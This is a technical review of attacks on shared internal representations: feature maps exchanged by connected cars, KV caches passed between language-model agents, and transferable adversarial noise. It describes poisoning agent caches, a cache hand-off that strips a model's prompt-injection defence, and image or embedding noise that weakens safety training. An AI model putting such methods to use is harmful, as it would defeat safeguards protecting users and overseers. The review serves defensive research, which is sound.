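CP-Guard+ and GLST both assume that the receiving car is trustworthy. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, because an attacker could corrupt the receiver's own features, for example by firing a laser at its LiDAR. Its defence, PRBI, still requires at least one uncompromised car, and uses the last trustworthy frame as its reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between detections in successive frames is about 0.8 in ordinary traffic but rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack.

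When the similarity drops, the defence splits the cars into two groups, runs the detector on each group's features, and compares both results with the reference. A group passes if its result is similar enough. If k cars are malicious, a random group contains none of them with probability about 1/2ᵏ, so the defence can estimate k from the pass rate. A pass rate of one quarter, for example, suggests two attackers. The suspects are the cars that have never been in a group that passed, and in later frames the defence groups the most suspicious cars together.

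On V2X-Sim, with two malicious cars out of five, PGD cut V2VNet's precision from 80.73 to 17.02, and the defence restored it to 68.93. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.35, so sharing was still worthwhile with the defence in place. Across three attacks, the defence recovered between 79% and 87% of the lost precision. It needed about 2.5 extra detector runs per frame, compared with about 7 for ROBOSAC.

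Identifying the attackers took about four frames or fewer with five cars, but about 100 frames with 15 cars and up to 500 (50 seconds at ten frames per second) with 20. The defence does exclude suspected cars while it searches. Yu and colleagues also assume that the first frame is clean and that the set of malicious cars stays fixed. The method relies on a sudden change in the detections, which an attacker could avoid by acting gradually.

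### When a half-metre error makes a car brake

All the results so far are detection scores, which don't reliably indicate how dangerous an attack is. A detector that outputs 300 phantom cars scores close to zero, but a driving system could easily detect that something is wrong. Zhang, Zhang and Mao instead designed an attack called PosePert to make a car drive unsafely while changing its detections very little.

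The attacker picks a car driving beside the victim and makes it appear slightly closer to the victim's lane in each frame, by at most half a metre. As in the tracker hijacking attack, the tracker registers the shift as movement. The forecast then shows the car cutting in, and the victim brakes. The attack can also hide a real obstacle by making it appear outside the lane.

To shift a car in one frame, the attacker does the following:

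1. It simulates the LiDAR points that a car at the false position would produce, and runs the ordinary encoder on them.
2. It multiplies the resulting features by a factor between 1.2 and 3, depending on the model, and pastes them into its own map. Honest cars report the car at its true position, so unscaled features would often lose out in the fusion.
3. A small trained network corrects the pasted features, using only what the attacker can see.

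The calculation takes 36 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use. The attacker knows the perception model's weights but not the victim's tracker, forecaster or planner, and doesn't see the other cars' features for the current frame.

Zhang and colleagues first replayed recorded traffic and attacked three frames per scene. The tracker's error grew to about 1.4 metres, which led to a forecasting error of 3 to 5 metres. In simulated OPV2V scenes, the other car's forecast path came within 3 metres of the victim in 25% to 46% of cases when the attacker optimised against the victim's own forecaster, and in 38% to 50% when the victim used a different one. A predicted gap of less than 3 metres would trigger emergency braking in common driving software.

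The rates were only 7% to 11% on V2X-Real, a dataset of real recordings. This is probably partly because the cars there were farther apart, normally about 7 metres at their closest, compared with 4.6 metres in OPV2V.

In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 trials, losing an average of 52% of its speed within a second. In 4 of 10 trials with a real obstacle, it braked dangerously late. The samples are small, but they link false features to changes in driving, which detection scores don't measure.

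#### Why existing checks miss it

The best existing defence caught no more than 13% of these attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. LUCIA caught 5% to 9%, barely better than chance. The attack changes less than 0.3% of the feature map, so it barely affects a comparison of whole maps. Checking the positions of bounding boxes does little better, because a 2-metre-wide car shifted half a metre sideways still overlaps its true position with an intersection over union of 0.6. The similarity check in PRBI might miss the attack for the same reason, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

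Their own defence, PoseGuard, compares the maps only around objects that could affect the victim's path. It caught 58% to 84% of the attacks on OPV2V and about half on V2X-Real.

PosePert also worked when the attacker and victim used different networks. In HEAL, cars with different encoders convert their features into a shared format. An attack trained on one encoder moved the box to the desired place in 87.5% of cases when the victim used another encoder, and in 73.3% when the victim used the same one. HEAL aligns features for every participant, including a malicious one, so the attacker doesn't have to align its surrogate with the victim as Tu and colleagues' attacker did.

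The attack needs a suitable car near the victim. Zhang and colleagues tested only research models in modular driving systems, so a planner that receives features directly from the fused map, as in UniAD, might react differently.

### False features or false sensor data?

A malicious participant could feed its own encoder a fake point cloud instead of altering its features directly. This would limit it to the reachable set, meaning feature values that some sensor data can produce. If altering features directly is more powerful, it should do more damage than fake sensor data under matched conditions.

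None of these studies makes that comparison with equal budgets, but Zhang and colleagues come close by testing PosePert one step at a time. The first step alone is roughly an attack with fake sensor data, because an ordinary encoder computes the features from a simulated point cloud. Scaling and correction then change the features in ways that sensor data might not. The table gives the share of single-frame attacks that moved the box to the desired place (overlap above 0.5), then the share that PoseGuard detected.

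| Fusion model and dataset | One PGD step on features | Simulated points only | With scaling | With scaling and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 14.0% / 5.0% | 41.7% / 9.3% | 59.3% / 82.3% | 75.0% / 96.0% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 9.0% / 5.3% | 67.7% / 15.0% | 90.3% / 95.0% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 15.1% / 6.0% | 62.0% / 10.0% | 77.3% / 85.0% | 93.3% / 98.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 18.5% / 8.5% | 58.0% / 9.0% | 59.0% / 68.0% | 76.0% / 80.5% |

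Manipulating the features raised the success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points compared with using simulated points alone. But the scaled features are up to three times as large, so the gain may come as much from the size of the change as from access to the interface. PGD had the same access and did much worse than the simulated points, probably because it took only one gradient step per frame and did not start from a realistic car.

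On V2X-Real, scaling the features by 1.2 raised the attack's success rate by only one percentage point but raised PoseGuard's detection rate from 9% to 68%. An attacker who expects the victim to run a detector like PoseGuard might therefore do better to fake the sensor data and leave the encoder's features unaltered.

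## What happens when language-model agents share internal state?

Developers often split a hard task among several copies of a language model, called agents, each with its own role. One may write a plan, another may criticise it, and a third may write the answer. In most of these systems the agents exchange text, so the sender must write its message one token at a time, the receiver must process it from the beginning, and anything the sender computed but didn't write down never reaches the receiver. Since 2025, several research systems have passed the sender's internal state instead. As with cars that share feature maps, this lets one participant write directly into another's computation.

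The shared state is usually a key-value (KV) cache. Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, the layer compares that token with all the earlier keys to give each earlier token an attention weight, then uses those weights to average the earlier values. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.

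*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which agents pass on their whole cache. Each agent processes its prompt and then takes several latent steps, feeding its last layer's output back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It then passes the keys and values from every layer to the next agent, which places them in front of its own. Only the last agent writes text. Accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than with single models or agents that exchange text, and the system ran about four times as fast as the text-based version. On an easy science test with the Qwen3-8B model, however, sharing caches scored slightly lower than exchanging text (98.8% compared with 99.1%).

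A cache is far larger than the text it replaces. The smaller Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with 8 sets of 128 numbers for the keys and as many for the values, which makes 73,728 numbers per token. The cache also grows along the chain. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) writes the memory that agent i passes on as

M_i = M_{i−1} ⊕ M_{i,prefill} ⊕ M_{i,reasoning},

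where ⊕ joins the parts end to end. The parts are the memory the agent received, the entries for its own prompt, and the entries from its latent steps. Because each agent only adds to the memory, an entry that an attacker alters early in the chain reaches every later agent.

Other systems share different states or serve different purposes. Interlat sends the last layer's hidden states, the numbers that a layer passes to the next stage of the model, according to *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). *KVCOMM* (2025) reuses caches mainly for speed, and processes prompts about 6.7 times as fast with three agents. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) blends the caches of models of different sizes without extra training, which raised accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points over a single model.

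### Reproducing a text attack inside the cache

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether an attacker could damage LatentMAS without any malicious text. The four agents, all running Qwen3-4B, were a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judger that writes the answer. The experiments compared changes to the hidden states inside an agent with changes to the cache that one agent passes to the next. The attacker could alter either during a run, but not the prompts, the weights, the judger or the final answer. Someone who has compromised the servers, or who supplies the software that moves the caches, might have this access.

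They ran the same problems with and without a malicious text instruction, kept those the system got wrong only with the instruction, and measured how the internal state differed. They then added a summary of that difference to clean runs. They tried three summaries: the average difference, the main direction of variation among the differences (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and a direction trained to make the wrong answers more likely.

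The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The clean system scored 87.0%, and the original text attacks on the planner, critic and refiner lowered this to 21.3%, 35.0% and 26.7%. Each entry is for the most damaging setting found in a limited search, which excluded settings that produced many unusable outputs.

| Summary | Planner's state | Critic's state | Refiner's state | Planner to critic | Critic to refiner | Refiner to judger |
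|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90.3% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 61.1% | 88.5% | 37.2% |
| PCA | 69.3% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.7% | 49.6% |
| Trained | 29.2% | 25.7% | 19.5% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 19.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that hand-offs are more vulnerable than the agents' internal states. The difference is clear with PCA but less consistent with the trained direction, which gave equal results for the refiner's state and its hand-off to the judger. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the trained direction cut accuracy from 60.4% to 3.1% inside the refiner but only to 46.3% at the refiner's hand-off. The tests also used the same range of strength settings for both, which raises the same budget problem as comparing image noise with feature noise.

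The scores in the table also seem to come from different samples. The main GSM8K test had 300 problems, but no whole number of correct answers out of 300 rounds to 43.4%, whereas 49 out of 113 does. A separate set of 113 problems was meant to test whether the attack carries over to new problems. If the hand-off scores come from that set, the clean score of 87.0% is not quite the right baseline for them. The gap between 43.4% and 69.3% is too wide for this mismatch to explain, but small differences in the table mean little.

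#### Keys, values and controls

With PCA, changing only the values in a hand-off left average accuracy at 87.9%, about the same as without an attack. Changing only the keys lowered it to 65.5%, and changing both lowered it to 47.2%. Keys determine which entries receive attention, so altered keys can redirect the receiver to the wrong part of the memory.

To check that the direction of the change mattered, Wang and colleagues added random noise of the same size at the same places. At the hand-off from planner to critic, accuracy was 87.9% with random noise and 43.4% with the PCA direction. The gap was similar at the next hand-off, but at the last one noise alone lowered accuracy to 72.3% on average, with large differences between runs. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because the noise reused the settings at which the attack direction had worked. Directions taken from differences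 between benign runs, including those between successful and failed runs, also did much less harm than the attack direction.

Some of the damage was a recognisable reasoning error. One problem asks how many grams of crisps someone can eat within a calorie limit, and the clean system correctly answered 48. Under both the text attack and a change to the planner's state, the system counted only whole servings and answered 0. Plain breakage is harder to rule out on the programming test because the filter for unusable outputs accepted settings in which up to 55% of the answers contained no code the grader could extract.

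Attacks on the hand-off between agents were easier to detect than changes inside an agent. A detector built only from clean runs caught 85% of the weakest PCA changes to keys and values, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. It caught only about 5% of equally weak changes to hidden states, no better than its false-alarm rate.

### When one specialist sends a bad cache

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, June 2026) studies a different arrangement, in which several specialists each hold part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short text statement and its full cache, and the coordinator combines the caches to answer the question. An optional verifier can read the statements but not the caches.

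On 65 questions from HiddenBench, a test in which no participant has all the evidence, Qwen3-4B agents gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time when they shared caches and 23.1% when they exchanged text. The difference of 7 questions is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, cache sharing scored 45.0% and text 24.4%. The text agents sent each other only short statements, so longer messages might have narrowed the gap. Cache sharing transferred an average of 279 megabytes per HiddenBench question.

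Brito and Baquero then made one specialist malicious. In the attacks on the cache itself, they changed only the entries from the specialist's five latent steps, not those for its prompt. The text versions are rough counterparts, because a sentence can't be multiplied by eight as cache entries can. The clean cache score is from the attack run, which got one fewer question right than the main run.

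| Attack | Exact match, cache sharing | Exact match, text counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Specialist argues for a wrong answer | 0.231 | 0.323 |
| Random replacement | 0.000 | 0.292 |
| Multiplication by 8 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
| Sign reversal | 0.354 | 0.277 |
| Random direction, normal size | 0.354 | not tested |
| Optimised direction, normal size | 0.077 | not tested |

The way attention works may explain why a few oversized entries are so destructive. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of each entry's score, and multiplying a key by 8 multiplies its score by 8. Suppose one entry has a score of 2 and ten others have a score of 1. The first entry gets 21% of the attention. Multiplying its key by 8 raises its score to 16 and gives it practically all of the attention, so the coordinator loses access to everything else. Reversing the key's sign instead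 changes the score to −2 and reduces the entry's share to 0.5%. The coordinator then mostly ignores that entry, which does little harm if the rest of the memory holds the evidence.

Size alone is also easy to check. A filter that dropped any specialist whose keys were more than 1.25 times as large as its peers' caught all 65 random replacements and all 65 multiplications. Exact match recovered to 0.338 and 0.385, respectively.

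The optimised attack kept the altered entries at a normal size, and the same filter caught none of them. It needed full access to the model and a separate optimisation for each question. When Brito and Baquero reused the noise from a neighbouring question, exact match fell only to 0.246, and using a single noise pattern for all questions did no harm. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the optimised attack lowered exact match from 0.470 to 0.160, again without triggering the filter.

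#### Is text safer?

The table is weak evidence that text is safer, even though none of the text attacks brought the score close to zero. Every attacked text score is higher than the clean text score of 0.231, but only by three to six questions. Malicious specialists are unlikely to have helped, so the text attacks probably had no measurable effect and the differences are noise. The text attacks were also not optimised in the way the strongest cache attack was. Text attacks on LatentMAS cut GSM8K accuracy by more than half, so malicious text can also be very harmful.

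The results support the narrower claim that reading the text cannot reveal what is wrong with the cache. When the verifier filtered specialists by their statements, exact match was only 0.154 under random replacement and 0.138 under multiplication by 8. The verifier also rejected many honest specialists.

### What authentication can and cannot stop

Brito and Baquero propose to protect the hand-off with a message authentication code, a standard technique in which the sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can recompute the tag and compare. Here the tag covers:

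- the identities of the specialist, the session and the model;
- the specialist's text statement;
- the shape and type of the data;
- a digest of the cache, which changes if any number in the cache changes.

The coordinator checks the tag before it uses the cache. In a replay of recorded runs, the scheme accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. A correct implementation should do this, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. The replay checked descriptions of the caches because the recorded runs had not stored the caches in full. In separate tests on actual data, the scheme rejected a change to a single value.

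If a specialist's cache fails the check, the coordinator can drop it and answer from the others. This gave an exact match of 0.338 on HiddenBench, the same as the clean system in the main run, and 0.450 on the 100 HotPotQA questions, compared with 0.470 without an attack.

The scheme cannot stop a compromised specialist, which holds the key and can compute a valid tag for a malicious cache. All the attacks in the table above assume a compromised specialist, so the scheme would stop none of them. The authentication code would detect the same changes only if someone else made them after an honest specialist had sent its cache.

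An authentication code does not hide the contents of a shared cache either. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's private inputs from the caches it shared. On one privacy test with Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time. They then trained the sending agents to transform their caches so that the decoder would fail but the system could still do its task. Attack success fell to 21.6%, and the system's helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

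### Watermarks in the cache

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, November 2026) proposed putting the proof of origin into the cache's numbers. Each agent has a secret key that selects 16 of the 128 positions in every key and value vector and assigns each a plus or minus sign. The agent adds or subtracts a small amount at each selected position, according to its sign. A checker with the same secret key multiplies the received numbers by the signs. In a genuine cache, the small changes all become positive and add up to a high score, while with the wrong secret key they cancel out.

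The watermark barely changed LatentMAS's accuracy, which was 92.4% on GSM8K with it and 92.0% without it. The largest change across four tests was a 2-point drop on medical questions, which is within sampling error. The checker accepts any cache that scores above 0.01. In 1,500 hand-offs, genuine caches scored at least 0.291, and checks with the wrong key scored at most 0.007.

Beheshti and Xu's results contradict their claim that the watermark is fragile, by which they mean that any change large enough to affect the agents' reasoning should also break the watermark.

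| Change to the cache | Watermark score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Rounding to 8-bit numbers (harmless) | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Average attack direction, keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Weak random noise, values only | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Strong random noise, keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |

The paper reports 100% detection under all these attacks, where "detection" means that the checker still found the watermark. Since a score above 0.01 counts as verified, the checker would have accepted every altered cache in the table. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because the attack that cut accuracy to 1.4% scored higher than harmless rounding.

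The paper also reports that the scores for individual layers identified all 17 attacked layers. That test compared clean and attacked copies of the same caches and averaged the results over 500 problems. A receiver has only one copy, so it would need some other baseline.

The watermark is better at detecting caches that come from the wrong source. When the secret key also depended on the question, an attacker's replay of a genuine cache from another question passed the check in only 1 of 500 cases, compared with all 500 when the key was fixed. The checker can also look for an early agent's watermark further down the chain. The planner's watermark was present at the judger in all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of 500 when the critic had discarded its input and made up its own. This catches some compromised senders that checking each hand-off separately would miss. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge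 that a compromised agent would still pass if it kept what it received and added harmful entries of its own.

### When one model reads and another answers

The agents attacked so far have all shared one model. Different models store information differently, so passing a cache between them usually requires a mapper, a component trained to translate one model's cache into a form the other can use. The answering model then works from a translated cache of text it never processed itself.

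Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that sharing internal state can remove a model's defences. For example, an assistant might have a cheaper model read a web page and pass its cache to the model that answers the user. The researchers tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted content such as web pages. The table shows how often the answering model followed the hidden instruction.

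| Model that reads the content | Model that answers | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Defended 8B | Defended 8B | 0.4% |
| Undefended 8B, no mapper | Defended 8B | 31.9% |
| Undefended 3B, eight different mappers | Defended 8B | 1.9% to 44.2% |
| Undefended 8B | Undefended 8B | 34.7% |

The second row is the most informative because no mapper could have distorted the cache. The defended model followed almost as many instructions as the undefended one, so its protection must depend mostly on how it reads the content. The rate fell to 1.9% with one mapper, but the model often refused the whole request in that case, so the low rate is not evidence of resistance.

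The answering model also complied with openly harmful requests significantly more often in 13 of the 24 combinations tested (three model families with eight mappers each), by up to 24.6 percentage points, even though nobody was attacking the system. It complied less often with four of the eight Llama mappers, but only two of these improvements remained when the model sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely word.

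When Baser and colleagues replaced the reading model with a public version with its safety training removed, compliance rose in all 24 combinations, by 16.3 to 45.4 points. This attacker only needs to control which model fills the cache, and doesn't have to write to the cache or compute any noise.

As a defence, Baser and colleagues trained a small correction that the receiver applies to each translated cache, so that the model answers as if it had read the text itself. Against the altered reading models used in training, compliance with harmful requests fell from 51.7–60.4% to 23.3–26.7%, within 4.5 points of the answering models' normal rates. The correction also reduced the rate at which the model followed hidden instructions from 29.6% to 10.0%, but largely by making the model refuse more requests, so it did not restore the defence against them. An attacker who knew the correction's weights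 and retrained the reading model against a stricter version of the correction raised compliance to 73.3–87.5%.

### Do tests on internal states overestimate the danger from text?

Testers sometimes attack a model's embeddings or hidden states because continuous values are easier to search than text. They hope that a model which withstands the internal attack will also withstand any adversarial text.

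Every prompt corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, so the best unrestricted attack on the embeddings must do at least as much harm as the best prompt of the same length. However, a real test may not find that attack.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the two kinds of test on single models. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, produced by eight training methods meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and tried to restore that knowledge. Five attacks used text. The other six changed the model itself, with one altering its embeddings, one its hidden states and four its weights.

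Models that were vulnerable to attacks on embeddings or hidden states also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks, so testing with internal attacks helps predict which models are weak. But Che and colleagues report that only fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training further on a few examples, outperformed the best text attacks. With the removal method that scored best overall, the model answered 26% of the test questions correctly, close to guessing. The best text attack raised this to 28% and the best fine-tuning attack to 66%, compared with 70% for the original model. The evidence for a conservative estimate therefore comes from changes to the weights, which an attacker at an interface does not make.

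The results on LatentMAS also show that testing attacks on internal state can underestimate the damage a text attack can do. The text attack on the planner reduced GSM8K accuracy to 21.3%, lower than any attack with the average or PCA directions. Only the trained direction reduced accuracy further, and it did so at all three hand-offs.

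## Do attacks on intermediate representations work on unseen models?

The strongest attacks on UniAD's features and on shared caches used the target model's own weights. Without those weights, an attacker must use noise built on a surrogate model.

Whether that noise transfers to the target depends largely on where the attacker adds it. Noise added at an interface usually fails on a separately trained model because the two models' features have different coordinates. Noise added to the input avoids this problem, even when it was chosen to disrupt the surrogate's features. Input noise chosen this way sometimes transfers better than noise chosen to change the surrogate's output.

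### Same function, different features

Suppose a layer outputs four features, z, and the next layer computes w·z with w = (4, 1, −3, −2). With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the noise (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) raises the output the most, by 1.0.

Suppose we now swap the first feature channel with the third and the second with the fourth, and move the weights on both sides of the layer to match. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, but its next layer has the weights (−3, −2, 4, 1). The same feature noise now lowers the output by 1.0. Averaged over all 24 orders of the four channels, its effect is zero. Image noise has the same effect on both networks because they compute the same function of the pixels.

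Each of UniAD's queries has 256 numbers, which can be arranged in 256! ways. The order a network learns depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights, so Tu and colleagues had to align their surrogate's features with the victim's before the surrogate's noise did much harm.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version. Their first network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its vector of features. The second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix, such as a permutation, so both networks give the same output. Adding the same noise δ to each network's features changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ.

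If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, the L2 noise that most harms the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The size of its effect on the second network averages about √(2/(πH)) of the original. For H = 256, that is 5%, and the chance that the effect reaches a quarter of the original is less than one in a thousand. The chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with H, but the average size of the effect falls only as 1/√H under Gupta and colleagues' formula, although they describe that decline as exponential.

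The theorem assumes that the two networks compute the same function, which guarantees that input noise transfers perfectly. Real networks differ in more than their coordinates, so Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and searched for a single noise pattern that would make classifiers mistake images of one class for another. Image noise worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the search. Noise at a hidden layer fooled the classifiers used in the search but had much less effect on the others.

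A larger noise budget strengthened the hidden-layer attack only on the classifiers it was built for. Optimising the noise against as many as seven classifiers at once did not help it transfer to unseen ones either. This is expected from the permutation argument, since the channel order in an eighth network can't be inferred from the order in the other seven. Noise at the earliest layer tested did transfer occasionally, perhaps because the classifiers' features had not yet diverged much. The budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0, far above those in most image attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence about imperceptible noise.

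### When interface noise does transfer

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They optimised a block of embeddings that weakened a model's safety training when placed before a prompt. The block mostly had no effect on independently developed models with embeddings of the same size. It did transfer, often with no loss of strength, among 13 versions of one Llama model fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time.

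They compared the models' internal features using two measures:

| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Cosine similarity compares features number by number, so it depends on the order of the channels. CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how a set of inputs is arranged in each model's feature space, so reordering or rotating the features doesn't change it. Some independent models therefore had nearly the same geometry in different coordinates. Cosine similarity is probably the better guide for an attacker who wants to copy noise from one model to another.

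Whether an attack works on an unseen model depends mostly on the modules after the interface, because they determine what the noise does. Gupta and colleagues tested this on vision-language models, in which a component called a projector converts image features into a form that a language model can process. Earlier studies had found that image noise meant to weaken safety training did not transfer between such models, but the noise that Gupta and colleagues optimised after the projector, using only the language model, did. An attacker might therefore succeed against a pipeline with an unfamiliar perception module if they know the module that receives its features.

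The permutation argument does not apply when the numbers passed between modules have a fixed meaning. A tracker that reports positions in metres gives the same coordinates to any forecaster. This may be why false car positions also misled forecasters that the attacker had not optimised against.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

An attacker who can change only the image can still use a surrogate's features to choose the noise. The best-known method is the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, designed to improve an existing adversarial image. It has three steps:

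1. Run an ordinary attack on the surrogate to turn the clean image x into an adversarial image x′.
2. Pass both images through the surrogate as far as a chosen layer l, and record the change in the features, F_l(x′) − F_l(x). This is the guide direction.
3. Start again from the clean image and search for a new image x″, within the same pixel budget, that maximises

(F_l(x″) − F_l(x)) · (F_l(x′) − F_l(x)).

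A large change along the guide direction gives a high dot product, even if the change also drifts somewhat from that direction. For example, if the guide is (3, 1), repeating that change scores 10. A change of (6, −1) scores 17, although it points about 28 degrees away from the guide. A change of (0, 9) is larger still but scores only 9, because it points mostly in another direction.

ILA pushes the features further than the original attack did, which is possible because the pixel budget limits only how far the image can move. The order of the surrogate's channels doesn't matter, because reordering them reorders both vectors in the dot product and leaves the score unchanged. The attacker sends only the finished image to the target.

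The table shows how accurately four CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled attacked images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. ResNet18 was the surrogate. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random start, and MI-FGSM adds momentum. Each attack took 20 steps. When ILA was used, it replaced the last ten.

| Classifier | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, then ILA | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, then ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
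| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILA lowered the unseen classifiers' accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points more than I-FGSM alone, but by only 3 to 7 points more than MI-FGSM. It also weakened the attack on the surrogate, which fits Huang and colleagues' view that ordinary attacks overfit to the model they are built on.

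#### Choosing the layer

The attacker can choose which layer to target without testing any other model. They run ILA once for each candidate layer. At every layer, they then measure how much further the resulting image moves the features than the original adversarial image did. For some candidates, a plot of this measurement against depth peaks at the layer that ILA targeted. Huang and colleagues choose the latest layer for which this happens.

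With ResNet18 as the surrogate, the rule selected the third of the network's four main blocks, which was also the best choice for all three unseen classifiers. With GoogLeNet, it selected a later layer than the best one, but the difference in accuracy was less than two percentage points.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why attacks on fairly late layers transfer better. The guide direction there is closer to a direction that fools many models, and the rest of the network is closer to linear, so a push in a straight line works better. In the last few layers, however, the surrogate's decision boundary becomes simpler than the one that different models share, and transfer gets worse.

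To test the first explanation, they replaced the guide with noise that fooled all four classifiers. As expected, this helped most at early layers. They built the noise with the same classifiers they used to measure transfer, so the result shows what a better guide could achieve but not what an attacker could obtain.

### Do feature objectives still transfer best?

*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally transfer better. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that two-stage attacks like ILA inevitably drift from their guide direction. Its method, ILPD, optimises the direction and size of the feature change in a single stage.

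Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings. The attacks below used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a pixel budget of 16/255 and a test set of 1,000 images. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, like the surrogate, while ViT is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them with attention. The table gives the share of attacked images that each target misclassified.

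| Attack | Objective | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Output | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Output | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| ILA | Features | 68.7% | 12.8% |
| ILPD | Output, with altered features | 87.4% | 44.6% |
| P2FA | Features | 97.9% | 43.7% |
| BFA | Features | 94.1% | 52.7% |
| MEF | Output | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | Output | 98.8% | 90.6% |

ILA still beats MI-FGSM on VGG-16, but not on ViT. BFA and P2FA, which give more weight to the features that matter most to the prediction, do much better on both.

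The best attacks now use the output loss. MEF searches for noise that still works after small changes, and OPS optimises over many random changes to the image and the noise. Feature objectives are therefore still a way to reduce overfitting, but no longer the most effective one in this benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of attacks from different categories, so adding a feature objective might still improve MEF or OPS.

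Some recent attacks use vision transformers as surrogates. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a network to generate image noise that makes a transformer's internal features as different as possible from those of the clean image. The attack can target the queries, keys and values inside the attention layers as well as each layer's output.

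In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this attack fooled ViT on 56.3% of images, the highest rate among seven attacks that use generative models. Its surrogates were transformers, which may explain this advantage. Its average over all 13 models and defences was 58.5%, however, compared with 75.1% for LTP, an older generator that also maximises feature differences.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the output loss but reduces the surrogate's internal gradients that seem specific to it. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the method improved on the best earlier attack by an average of 7.2% against other transformers but only 2.3% against convolutional networks. Even attacks designed to exploit what models have in common seem to transfer better between similar architectures.

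### Early features and narrow regions of success

A successful attack may depend on features that only the surrogate has. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) looked for this dependence in image attacks that weaken the safety training of multimodal models, which process images and text. At each layer of the surrogate, they gradually replaced the attacked image's features with those of an ordinary image.

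At the 31st layer, near the output, the attack still worked when 60% of the mixture came from the attacked image, but at the 11th layer it needed more than 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that attacks fail to generalise because they rely on early, model-specific features, which have narrower regions of success than later features.

The narrowing is clear in their plots, but it doesn't prove that early features are more specific to one model. Features mixed at the 11th layer pass through many more layers than those mixed at the 31st, and any of these layers can magnify the change. By the 31st layer the response is nearly settled, so some tolerance is expected. Gupta and colleagues' classifiers showed the opposite pattern, with the most transfer at the earliest layer, but their noise entered directly at that layer, while Lin and colleagues' noise entered through the pixels.

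Lin and colleagues' method, FORCE, widens the region in early layers where the attack succeeds and weakens overly influential fine-grained patterns in the noise. They tested it on 100 requests that the models should refuse, with up to 100 attacked images per request.

| Type of target model | Success with PGD | Success with FORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Three with an adapter between image encoder and language model, like the surrogate | 53% to 84% | 64% to 92% |
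| Two that process images and text together from the start | 1% and 5% | 2% and 11% |
| Three commercial models from 2025 | 1%, 1% and 10% | 2%, 2% and 10% |

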